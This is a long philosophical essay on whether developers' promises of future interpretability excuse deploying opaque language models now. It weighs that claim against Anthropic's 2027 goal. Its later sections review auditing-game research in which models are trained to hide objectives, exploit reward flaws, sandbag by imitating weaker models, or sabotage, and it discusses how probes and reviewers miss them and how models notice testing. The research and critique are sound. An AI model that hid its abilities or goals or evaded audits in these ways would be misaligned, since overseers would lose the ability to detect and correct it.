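# When a promise to understand AI later stops excusing its use now

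## What is being excused, and what kind of excuse a promise is

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text how to write, answer questions and produce computer code. They are opaque in the sense that their developers can watch what they do but cannot explain their internal computation in enough detail to predict their behaviour. Companies sell them anyway, which critics call reckless. Some developers reply that they are doing the research that will explain the models later. This reply is a promissory excuse, the claim that an agent is not to blame for acting without required knowledge now because it has undertaken to get that knowledge later. Whether the excuse works depends on the ethical question of how a promise affects blame, and on what developers have in fact promised and delivered.

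### Opaque to the people who made it

A model is opaque even though its developer can inspect everything in it. It is a file of numbers, often many billions of them, together with a program that combines those numbers with others that represent the user's text. The developer can print any number in the file and record every intermediate result while the program runs, but has no explanation of what all these numbers are doing together.

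The reason is how the numbers are set. During training, an automatic procedure feeds the model a piece of text, compares its guess at the next word with the real one, and shifts the numbers slightly towards a better guess, repeating this an enormous number of times. People choose the procedure and the data, but not the numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In ordinary software, such as a food delivery app, a customer can add a tip because a programmer wrote that function. This example comes from *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude. He concedes in it that nobody knows precisely why a model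 picks one word over another.

We also can't safely assume that a model reaches a right answer the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small model that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. A person would add and carry, but the model used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. The review also mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Such a model would score well on a test set full of anglers' snapshots.

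Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour by examining its internal computation. Researchers first looked at single neurons, the small units whose values the program computes at each step, but found that many responded to several unrelated things. Anthropic and others then used sparse autoencoders to search for combinations of neurons that each track one recognisable concept. Amodei reports more than 30 million of these "features" in one mid-sized commercial model, and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas activates and, together with one for "capital", leads to the answer Austin.

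Tracing one answer is still much less than understanding the model. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals with it. This standard is demanding, and it is useful here because an outsider could check whether it has been met.

Behavioural testing judges a model by its outputs, without examining its internal computation. Testers set the model tasks, try to provoke it into misbehaving, and read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This written reasoning is also an output, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Anthropic gives this mismatch as an example of a problem that is hard to see from outside and that its interpretability team hopes to find. Amodei compares questioning a model to test for deceit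 with asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist, where one may learn something from the reply but nobody would rely on it.

Behavioural testing still has value. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, summarises a May 2026 report based on interviews with 25 experts. The report found that existing oversight methods, most of which look at behaviour, largely work well on today's systems. It also found that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust what they do, and that newer methods are not mature enough to make up for what oversight stands to lose. So a developer who deploys an opaque model does know how it behaved in the situations somebody thought to test.

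### Justification, excuse and exemption

Suppose somebody accuses a developer of releasing a product it does not understand, and the developer does not deny it but replies, "We are working on it." What kind of answer is that?

Most later writers start from the distinction between justifying and excusing conduct that the philosopher J. L. Austin drew in *A Plea for Excuses* (1957). We justify an act when we accept responsibility for it but deny that it was bad, and we excuse it when we admit that it was bad but deny full responsibility. Austin's example is a dropped tea-tray. Saying that an emotional storm was about to break out justifies dropping the tray, since that was a sensible way to head off the row, while saying that there was a wasp excuses it.

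Another kind of answer, which the philosopher Gary Watson called an exemption, denies that blame could apply to the agent at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility* gives young children and people with severe psychological impairments as typical cases. In *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, Heyndels reports the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi's way of distinguishing exemptions from excuses, which is that we keep making moral demands of people we excuse but stop making them of people we exempt.

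Developers cannot plausibly claim an exemption, and a developer who makes promises has in effect given up that claim, because a promise invites others to demand something. The developer could still be offering either a justification or an excuse, and the same words can serve as both. In his essay, Amodei is calling for more research, not answering a charge of recklessness, but what he writes could be used for either defence. "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it," he writes of AI progress. Used as a defence, this is a justification, namely that opaque models are coming whatever any one company does, so it is right for a careful company to build and study them. Elsewhere he calls the general ignorance of how models work unprecedented in the history of technology, says that people are right to be concerned about it, and adds that Anthropic and others have been trying for several years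 to solve the problem. That sounds more like an excuse, because he accepts that something is wrong and says that people are working to fix it.

Some acts are hard to classify as justified or only excused. Gardner, in *Justification, Excuse, and Mitigation in Criminal Law*, imagines a fire engine that runs a red light on its way to a fire and causes a serious accident. The driver may have acted rightly given the emergency, or only understandably under pressure. The same question could be asked about a developer who says that competitors left no time to wait.

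Whether release is justified or merely excused matters because the two defences fail in different ways. A justification depends on the balance of reasons, and interpretability research is only one of those reasons, so release might still be right without it. An excuse depends on what this particular developer has undertaken, so it fails if the undertaking does, and it is not available to a rival who releases an equally opaque model without doing any research. *What Is an Excuse?* (Kelly, 2013) allows for this difference by separating the judgment that an act is wrong from the judgment that the agent is to blame, so that two people can do the same wrong and deserve different amounts of blame.

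An excuse also doesn't remove all responsibility for a wrong. Austin remarked that "few excuses get us out of it completely", and Kelly holds that excuses come in degrees. Sliwa argues in *The Power of Excuses* that an excuse changes how others may respond to a wrong without making every response inappropriate. People exposed to an opaque model could still ask for an explanation, or trust the developer less from then on. A developer who offers a justification instead concedes none of this. One who switches between excuse and justification as convenient gets the advantages of both, admitting no wrong while the research goes well and pointing to the balance of benefits when it goes badly.

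### The argument set out

Read as an excuse, "we are working on it" compresses an argument with four premises.

1. Whoever deploys a model has a duty to understand it.
2. Nobody can meet that duty yet for the models now in use.
3. The deployer has undertaken to meet it by some time.
4. The risk to other people in the meantime is tolerable.
5. So the deployer is not to blame, until that time, for deploying a model it does not understand.

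Each premise can fail. The first fails if deployers owe the public only reliable performance, as the AI researcher Sayash Kapoor argues in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook*. In that case there is nothing to excuse. The second fails if adequate methods exist and the deployer has not used them. The third fails if the deployer expressed only a hope or a forecast, which may be true of Anthropic's stated goal, from April 2025, of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. The fourth fails if the risk is too high, or if nobody can say how high it is.

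The duty in premise 1 has support within the AI industry. Amodei calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI systems work, and in the same essay he thought such systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Because he was writing about those systems and not every chatbot, his words support a duty that grows with a model's power, but they don't establish how much understanding is enough.

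Premise 2 explains why the promise concerns the future, but it cannot by itself excuse what the developer does now. Philosophers widely accept that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But the duty here is to understand what one deploys, and every developer can meet it today by not deploying. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, describes a doctor whose phobia of spiders makes her recoil from the vial her patient needs. Bruno argues that if she really is unable to pick it up, she has no obligation to. A developer differs from the doctor because it can choose not to deploy a model it may be unable to understand, however expensive that choice might be.

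The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 4, but the less anyone understands a model, the harder it is to show that the risk of using it is tolerable. Amodei writes that opacity makes it hard to know how dangerous these systems are. The evidence for premise 4 has to come mostly from behavioural testing, and its quality can fall as models improve. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that covered "Model 2", a model it had no plans to release. According to Axios, in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was less confident in its assessment of this model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in capability. Lower confidence does not mean that the risk is high, but a developer does have to re-establish premise 4 as its models improve.

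### Why this is not a plea of ignorance

The promissory excuse differs from "I didn't know", though it can look like a version of it. In Sliwa's example, Jones stirs poison into Smith's tea. If Jones has every reason to think the powder is sugar, he has an excuse. If he took the packet from the bathroom closet and never looked at the label, he has none, because his ignorance results from carelessness. If he thinks the powder might be poison and stirs it in without checking, he has knowingly risked Smith's life.

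Developers of opaque models cannot be the innocent Jones, because they are aware of their ignorance and have acknowledged it in print. If anyone, they resemble the Jones who suspects, except that they are investigating. But the tea is being served in the meantime, and an inquiry that may produce results in some years' time does not help the person drinking now. The difference between the developer and the gambler has to lie in the size of the risk together with the seriousness of the undertaking, so the argument needs both premise 3 and premise 4, unlike a plea of ignorance, which needs neither.

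Knowing that you are ignorant can also change which act is right. Bruno discusses the philosopher Frank Jackson's case of Jill, a doctor treating a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Nearly everyone agrees that she should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better. The cautious choice is right because she knows she cannot tell B from C, so she needs no excuse for making it.

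Bruno uses the case to attack the standard definition of a full excuse, under which the act was wrong but the agent is not at all to blame. If ignorance changes what a person ought to do, many people we call excused by ignorance did nothing wrong. Some philosophers disagree, holding that even a conscientious doctor may sometimes knowingly do what is objectively wrong. Bruno presents his conclusion as a doubt about full excuses, not a refutation.

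The practical lesson for developers is the same either way. The first question for a developer who knows they don't understand their model is whether they had an option like drug A, such as a narrower release, a later one, or one confined to uses that the tests cover well. A developer who took such an option may be justified without the promise, but one who passed it over badly needs it. The analogy is limited, because one of Jill's two unknown drugs is certain to kill, whereas nobody has shown that today's models carry odds like that, and holding back a useful model also has drawbacks.

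The developer's excuse therefore has to come from the promise, which on Sliwa's account is unlikely to supply one. She argues that an excuse must show that the wrong does not reflect the lack of a morally adequate intention at the time of acting, and she calls intentions about the future "irrelevant to excuses". A student caught cheating is not excused by announcing a firm plan to be honest next term. A promise to understand models later can excuse the developer only if it bears somehow on what the developer is doing now.

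## How a promise about later can affect blame now

A developer might argue in four ways that its promise affects how we should judge what it is doing now. The promise could be evidence that the developer cares now about the people its models may harm. The release and the research could be parts of one course of action, which we should judge as a whole. Later understanding could make up for the earlier risk. Or the people at risk could have agreed to wait for that understanding.

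### A promise as a sign of good will

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson points out that somebody who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you just as much as somebody who does it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. He argues that we demand some degree of goodwill or regard from the people we deal with, and that we resent an injury when it seems to show they lacked it. Pleas such as "he didn't know" and "they left him no alternative" excuse a person by showing that he had this regard even though he caused the injury.

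A promise could support a plea of this kind. If a developer has put money and people into finding out how its models work because it worries about the harm they might do, that is a fact about its attitude today. The developer could then answer Sliwa, since it would be relying on a present intention. But the promise itself would add very little, because a developer who provided the same spending, staff and limits on release without promising anything would show just as much regard for others.

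An idle promise can even make matters worse. Liberman (2019), in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, imagines somebody who promises to come to an anxious friend's party but will probably drop out if he hears of a better one. He may fail to turn up, and he also fails to respect his friend by so lightly taking on an obligation to her in particular. A company that announced a research programme to quieten its critics, and would drop it once a rival pulled ahead, would wrong the public in the same way, on top of any harm its models did. Outsiders would need evidence beyond the announcement to tell such a company from a sincere one.

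A developer that sincerely means well still cannot plead ignorance, because developers have already given up that plea. According to De Mesel's *P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility*, Strawson later included knowledge among the conditions of responsibility, and a developer knows that it is taking a risk. Strawson also excuses people who cause an injury reluctantly, for reasons that acceptably override their reluctance. But such a reason, like the claim that opaque models are coming anyway, would help the developer whether or not it had promised anything.

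In some ways a promise to do better resembles a request for forgiveness more than an excuse. Strawson writes that to ask for forgiveness is partly to admit that one's attitude deserved resentment and partly to repudiate that attitude for the future. But people who ask forgiveness for treading on someone's hand have normally stepped off it first, while a developer who is still deploying the model hasn't stopped doing what it promises to correct. Kelly holds that excuses come in degrees, and in line with that view, good will can reduce the developer's blame, but only to the extent that the developer is already taking care.

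### Judging the release and the research together

Perhaps we should judge releasing a model as the first step in a plan that also includes learning to understand it. Even if that plan is good, whether it reduces the blame for the release depends on how we should judge somebody who could finish the plan but may not.

Philosophers discuss the problem through the example of Professor Procrastinate, best known from a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. An editor invites him to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, and the review would come very late or not at all, which would be worse than if he had declined. The question is whether he should accept, given that only his own procrastination would stop him from writing the review.

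The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) explains the two main answers. Actualists hold that he ought to decline, because what counts is what he would in fact do. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts he could perform. A developer who points to what its research could achieve reasons like a possibilist, while a critic who points to past delays reasons like an actualist.

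Both answers have troubling implications when the stakes are higher. Suppose somebody will die if Procrastinate accepts and does not write. Possibilists still have to say he ought to accept, though they can add that he has a conditional obligation to decline, given that he is not going to write. Critics of actualism complain that it lets people out of obligations for being lazy or vicious. The encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. Actualists have to say he ought to kill the one, even though he could kill nobody.

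In a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), the actualists Jackson and Pargetter hold that Procrastinate ought to say no and, surprisingly, that he also ought to say yes and then write. He cannot do both, but he can still avoid doing wrong, because if he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he would not write, and the duty to say no would disappear. The first duty concerns the choice between yes and no, and the second concerns the choice between complete courses of action. By this reasoning, releasing a model and then understanding it could be the best course open to a developer, while releasing it would still be wrong for a developer who was not going to understand it afterwards.

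Actualists and possibilists agree that Procrastinate does wrong if he accepts and never writes, so their dispute has limited bearing on the developer's excuse. Actualists say he was wrong to accept, while possibilists say he was wrong not to write. A developer that reasons like a possibilist may therefore escape criticism at the time of release, but it must accept criticism later if it fails to do what it could have done.

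Possibilists also consider only what an agent is able to do. Procrastinate can sit down and write his review, but no developer can explain a large model's computation just by deciding to, so even a possibilist can't assume that the research will succeed. The developer can pay for the research, keep people on it, and withdraw the model if the research fails.

A developer can also take steps now that make those later acts more likely, and possibilists seem too lenient about skipping such steps. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could give money to charity tomorrow but will do so only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilists have to permit him to play video games tonight instead, because he could still give tomorrow, even though he will give nothing if he plays. A developer that could bind itself to withdraw a model, but prefers to trust its future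 self, is in much the same position as Andy.

The question is simpler for outsiders. Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend who knows his habits whether to accept. Possibilists can agree that she should tell him to decline, because she has to do the best she can, and she cannot make him write. Regulators and customers who hear a developer's promise are in the friend's position. Whether or not Procrastinate himself should accept, they have to go by how likely the developer is to deliver.

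### What chance of delivery is enough

An invented example shows how much the chance of later understanding matters. Suppose that deploying a model brings 10 units of benefit a year for five years. The expected harm is 14 units a year while the model is opaque, and falls to 2 once the developer understands the model well enough to correct its faults. Each opaque year therefore produces an expected net loss of 4 units, and each later year an expected net gain of 8.

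If understanding arrives after two years, the total is 2 × (−4) + 3 × 8 = +16. If it never arrives, the total is 5 × (−4) = −20. Not deploying scores 0. Let *p* be the chance that understanding arrives after two years, and suppose that otherwise it never does. Deployment then breaks even when

16*p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 0,

which gives *p* = 20/36, or about 56%. If understanding is three years away, success brings only +4, and the developer needs an 83% chance of delivery. If it is four years away, even certain delivery leaves a loss of 8.

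Suppose two years pass and the research has not succeeded. The developer asks for two more years and, since it plans to keep deploying, counts five years from the new starting point. The calculation is the same as before, so a 56% chance is again enough. The same thing happens after four years and after six. By then deployment has done 24 units of harm, although every decision to continue passed the test.

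The developer's arithmetic is correct, and a decision about the future should ignore the losses of earlier years, because stopping would not recover them. But the developer should have lowered its estimate of the chance of success. If each two-year attempt had a 56% chance, three failures in a row would happen only about 9% of the time, so these failures are fairly strong evidence that the chance was lower from the start.

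The developer also needs to justify starting a new five-year period. If it had kept the original period, only three years would have remained after the first failure, and success after two more years would have brought −8 + 8 = 0, so even certain success would only have broken even. The developer may reply that a new period is realistic because it will have replaced the model by then. But the new period would then cover a new model, which the research may be further from explaining. An actualist would add that a developer who will always ask for two more years is choosing more than two years of risk. If it had bound itself to stop at the deadline, failure would do less harm and a lower chance of success would be enough.

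The sum compares deployment only with doing nothing, when a narrower release might be better than both. It also treats the expected harm of 14 as known, although the model's opacity makes it hard to know. And that figure could represent either many small injuries or a slight chance of a catastrophe, which most people would regard as different.

The most serious omission is how the benefits and harms are distributed. Even when understanding arrives on time, the total of +16 consists of 50 units of benefit and 34 of harm. If customers enjoy the 50 and other people suffer the 34, the total gives those other people no reason to accept the harm. Broome (2024), in a Tanner Lecture, recalls the surgeon who could kill one innocent visitor and use her organs to save five patients. This would be wrong despite the net benefit. Deployment is less stark, because the developer imposes a risk and does not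 pick out a victim, but it still needs some justification to the people who are worse off.

### Whether later understanding can make up for earlier risk

One answer would be that the developer leaves those people no worse off overall, as airline passengers hope to do when they pay for tree planting. The philosophers Barry and Cullity (2021) ask in *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* when an act that reduces risk can make another, risky act permissible. They return to the question in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?* with the example of Meg, who takes a motor boat out on a river that people downstream drink from. Her engine releases a toxin, but at the same time she runs an extractor that removes as much as she adds. Nobody downstream is more likely to fall ill than if she had stayed at home, so she imposes no risk on them. Her neighbour Greg makes the same trip but runs his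 extractor in a different river. This helps the people who live along that river, but it is not clear how it could justify the danger to the people downstream of his boat.

Meg's extractor cleans the river, but later understanding does not remove harm already done. It is more like fitting a filter to one's own boat two summers late. In the numerical example, it cuts the yearly harm from 14 units to 2 but does not undo the 28 units from the first two years. People who lost money, health or reputation because of the opaque model get nothing back when the developer finds out why. The developer could compensate them, but would have to promise that separately.

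Barry and Cullity discuss delay because people who offset their emissions usually do so afterwards. They defend this by arguing that the delay is tiny compared with the time over which the harm occurs. They start from Broome's estimate that a lifetime of emissions without offsetting shortens other people's lives by about six months in total. That estimate assumes that the emissions stay in the atmosphere for more than a thousand years, so offsetting them a year late leaves only about a thousandth of the harm, or about four hours of life. In the model example, by contrast, the developer's delay lasts two of the five years, and 28 of the 34 units of harm occur during it.

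Eventual success would also not show that the release had been safe. Barry and Cullity judge recklessness by the evidence we can reasonably expect someone to have when they act. A person who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if the bullet was always going to miss. Similarly, a developer who released a model despite poor odds and then made a lucky discovery would still have taken the risk.

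Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* retells a case that raises another obstacle, which Barry and Cullity call Business Opportunity. The people downstream hire a man to extract 100 units of toxin. He does so, then goes boating and releases 100 units himself. He cannot count the extraction as offsetting the release, because he already owed it to them. The promissory excuse has the same problem because it accepts that whoever deploys a model has a duty to understand it. A developer who does the research later is performing that duty late, and so cannot count the research as offsetting the risk. The developer could avoid this problem by denying the duty, but that would mean abandoning the excuse.

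A developer who says opaque models are coming anyway might claim a different sort of offset, in which a careful developer replaces a reckless one. Barry and Cullity consider a man who pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip and then makes an equally dirty trip himself. They think he acts wrongly, because he may not take credit for stopping somebody else's pollution. Berkey agrees, at least if there is no way to clean the river, since the man would be using Ned's bad intentions to justify his own trip. He is more lenient if the man could have made his trip permissible by running an extractor to clean the river at the same cost. As long as nobody knows how to remove the risk of an opaque model, the developer's situation is closer to the case on which they agree. The developer has a better argument than the man if its model is less dangerous than the one it displaces, because the two boat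 trips were equally dirty.

### Who has agreed to wait

Meg adds no risk, so she does not need anyone to accept one. A developer who does add risk might still be blameless if the people who bear it had agreed to give the developer time, as a lender can agree to wait for repayment. With AI models, it is hard to say who could give that agreement.

A promise is made to someone, as the philosopher Berislav Marušić says in Marshall's interview *evidence agency and bad faith*. Who can release the promisor depends partly on why promises bind. Liberman (2020) sorts the main theories by whether they appeal to a social convention, to the expectations a promise raises, or to a power to bind ourselves to one another, and thinks each captures part of the truth. The philosopher David Owens defends the view that a promise transfers authority over some part of the promisor's conduct to the promisee. This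 view easily explains why the promisee can release the promisor, and why promisors, having given the authority away, cannot release themselves.

A developer that renews its promise by moving its own deadline, as in the numerical example, acts as if it were both promisor and promisee. It may have excellent reasons for the delay, but announcing a delay does not release it from the original promise. Only the people it made the promise to can do that, and those who never heard of the original date have not agreed to a new one by keeping quiet.

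Customers can accept some risk for themselves, though with an opaque model neither they nor the developer can say exactly what that risk is. They have no right to accept it on behalf of others. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applications cannot consent for the applicants, and if a criminal uses a model to defraud someone, the victim may never have dealt with the developer.

Politicians also make promises to a whole public. Liberman points out that voters rely on campaign promises in deciding whom to support, and a politician who fails to behave well can lose that support later. People affected by someone else's use of a model have no such vote over its developer. A government could grant the developer time on their behalf and attach conditions, which is perhaps the nearest thing to a release that a whole public can give. But the developer would then have permission because the government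 gave it, not simply because the developer had made a promise.

### What a developer can sincerely promise

How far others may hold a developer to its words depends on whether it made a forecast, stated a goal, or made a promise. If a company writes "We expect to explain our models by 2030" and doesn't do so, it was mistaken but has not broken a promise. If it writes "Our goal is to explain our models by 2030", others have reason to expect a serious attempt. According to D'Cruz and Kalef's *Promising to Try* (2015), intending to do something includes believing that one has a good chance of succeeding. Promising to do it communicates a confident form of that belief and invites others to rely on it. Only a promise gives others a claim to the result. Anthropic's stated goal for 2027, taken literally, gives them at most a claim to an effort to reach it.

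A developer that promises a result it will probably not achieve faces a general problem that Marušić (2013) discusses in *Promising against the Evidence*. Someone who makes a promise despite evidence that they may well fail seems insincere if they believe the evidence, and irrational if they believe they will succeed anyway. Marušić thinks we can avoid both charges when success is up to us. In his view, people who promise to be faithful should decide what they will do in light of their reasons, rather than predict it from how often other couples fail. They should treat those failures as a warning of how hard it will be.

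An example from Marušić's interview with Marshall shows why this helps a developer only a little. Suppose you want to run a marathon whose organisers assign places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of running the race. You can decide to run because running is up to you, but only on condition that you get a place, which is not up to you. Paying for a research team year after year is like running the race, while discovering how a large model works is much more like getting a place in the lottery. Even on Marušić's permissive view, then, a developer has to base how confidently it speaks about the discovery on the evidence.

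Others are stricter. Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, argues that promising against the evidence is always morally problematic, but that our evidence often supports more confidence than other people's failures would suggest. D'Cruz and Kalef would let Procrastinate, with his dismal record, promise only to try. They compare him to a friend with an unreliable car who promises to try to meet you at the station, which is considerate because it warns you to make other plans. For Liberman, a good promise is compatible with uncertainty about outside events, but not with doubt about one's own strength of will. Liberman also requires the promisor to believe, blamelessly, that they will be able to do what they promise. A developer who privately thought success unlikely would fail that condition too.

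People can abuse promises to try. D'Cruz and Kalef describe a car salesman who takes a small deposit on Friday and promises only to try to hold the car until Monday. Holding the car takes little effort, so he has used the language of promising without making a promise. Marušić (2017), in *What's wrong with promising to try?*, argues that it is always wrong to promise merely to try to do something that is entirely up to us, because this presents our choice as if it depended on circumstances beyond our control. A developer can therefore reasonably promise to try to understand its models, but it has much less reason to promise only to try to publish its findings or withdraw a model when the research fails, because those actions are largely up to it.

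A promise to try also gives the developer a weaker excuse. You can take a taxi if your friend's car breaks down, but someone whose loan application goes through an opaque model often has no alternative. A developer that estimated its chance of delivery at 60% could argue from the figures above that deployment was worthwhile, but D'Cruz and Kalef would say that a 40% chance of failure is too high for it to promise success. Its main defence would be the balance of benefit and harm, which is a justification rather than an excuse, and it could make an outright promise only about its own conduct.

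## What the promise has to say: deadline, milestone and test

Anthropic's goal for 2027 comes from one sentence in Amodei's essay of April 2025. The sentence gives a result and a date, so it is more than an assurance that research is under way. But it leaves open what Anthropic would have to show, by when and to whom, and those gaps matter to anyone who wants to cite the goal to excuse using AI now.

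### Three clocks in one essay

Amodei writes that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. For the field as a whole, he would bet strongly that interpretability, on its current trajectory, will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI (an "MRI for AI") within 5 to 10 years. Counting from April 2025, that is between 2030 and 2035. He also warns that systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

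Anthropic has a goal for 2027, but it has not promised a working MRI by then. Its chief executive has bet that the MRI will be ready by 2035 at the latest, and the powerful systems might arrive before either date. If they arrived as early as he warns, and his bet was right, people would live with them for two to nine years before the MRI was ready.

The goal and the bet can both be reasonable, since detecting most problems in the models of 2027 may be easier than diagnosing very advanced AI. But then the goal can at most excuse the release of fairly ordinary models. To excuse releasing powerful ones, a developer would have to rely on the bet, which is only a forecast.

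Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence, and says he is very concerned about deploying such powerful systems without a better handle on interpretability. He does not say that Anthropic will hold them back until it has one. He comes closest when he predicts that scans of this kind will probably be a key part of how the company tests and deploys its most capable models.

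### What would count as success

"By 2027" usually means before 2027 begins, which gave Anthropic twenty months from the date of the essay. Many people also use the phrase to mean before 2027 ends, which would give Anthropic thirty-two. In early December 2026, the deadline is therefore either less than four weeks away or almost thirteen months away. Anthropic and a critic could agree on every research result and still disagree about whether the work is late.

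The other words are looser. "Reliably" could mean that the method finds the same flaw every time, works on every kind of model, or rarely raises a false alarm. "Can" might refer to a demonstration in a research paper or to a check on every model before release. As for "problems", Amodei hopes a scan will eventually find tendencies to deceive or to seek power, weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), and a model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. These differ greatly in how much harm they can do. If every problem counts equally, a method that found sixty harmless quirks among a hundred problems but missed the one tendency to deceive would still have detected "most" of them.

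Even "interpretability" is ambiguous here, because people who examine a model's internals nearly always talk to it as well. If they find a flaw, somebody has to work out whether they would have found it from the outputs alone.

A developer can also detect a problem in a model without fully understanding the model. A scan that flagged every instance of deceit would be useful but would not explain much else. A developer could therefore fully reach the 2027 goal and still be far from meeting a general duty to understand what it deploys.

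Amodei concedes part of this when he discusses regulation. He thinks governments shouldn't yet require companies to scan their models, because the practice is so undeveloped that it is unclear what a law should specify. He would instead have them require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before release. That is a sensible view of the law in 2025, but if a legislator could not specify the scan well enough to require it, outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had achieved its goal either.

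### The missing denominator

The hardest word to test is "most". To know what share of problems a method detects, we have to divide the number it found by the total, and nobody knows the total because it includes problems nobody has found.

The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem when it built a monitor to catch models cheating on its tests. The institute's staff estimated how much the monitor missed by comparing its results with cheating that people had identified by hand. But people miss cheating too, so the institute presents its counts as lower bounds.

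Two independent methods can give a rough estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Suppose the first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second method found half of the first's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws, so the total is about 60. Together the methods found 50, which leaves about 10 undiscovered. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. The estimate is too low, however, if flaws that escape one method tend to escape the other, which seems likely for anything a model is hiding.

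Researchers get around the problem by planting the flaws themselves. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, give it to people who do not know what is wrong with it, and see whether they find out. Researchers call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice used in biology, and they call the exercise an auditing game.

### Auditing games

Amodei's essay mentions an early game of this kind, which Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). A red team trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used for its training and to conceal this aim. Four blue teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei adds that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively.

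This was an encouraging result on a real test with a known answer. But the test involved only one flaw in one model, and the teams used other techniques too, so we cannot tell from their success how much interpretability contributed. The teams also did not have to examine any sound models, so the game could not measure false alarms.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, added benign models as decoys. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Their red team made two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and gave the benign ones odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any benign model was. It also had to present evidence clear enough to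 satisfy the referee, who enforced the rules.

The blue team had 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and flagged all three benign models. Reading the models' outputs helped little, because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model closely. Probes, which are simple programs trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal values, did better but also reacted to the odd habits. When the blue team was then allowed to train the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly.

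Investigators did better in a game at Anthropic in January 2026. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes five models, three of which were trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher who did not know which models were which studied the results for up to two hours and identified all five correctly. The agent's own summary and scores had pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because clear evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, and the audit relied on reading what they wrote.

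*AuditBench* replaces the human investigators with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the game many times with different tools. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 flaws, such as flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They used two ways of planting each flaw and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses each time.

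With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool, a behavioural one in which a helper model writes many varied openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Interpretability tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the flaw from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse than it was with no extra tool. Part of the trouble was that the agent failed to follow up good leads. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking the model general questions about puzzles and code.

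Three tools in *AuditBench* found most of the flaws, if "most" means more than half, and none of the three was an interpretability tool. In the sandbagging game, the probes looked more promising and the outputs were misleading. The difference probably comes from the kinds of flaw involved, since a habit of flattery shows up in conversation, while a good imitation of a weaker model leaves little to notice. A developer could therefore reach "most", or fall short of it, just by choosing which flaws to plant.

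### Why planted flaws may mislead

When researchers plant flaws in a model, they can calculate what share of them a test finds, but that share may not hold for flaws that arise in ordinary training. They usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model further on that one subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared 33 models trained this way with the originals. The extra training left traces in the models' internal values that could be read even while the models processed unrelated text. The researchers concluded that these traces are artificially strong compared with those of ordinary training, which mixes many aims and kinds of data.

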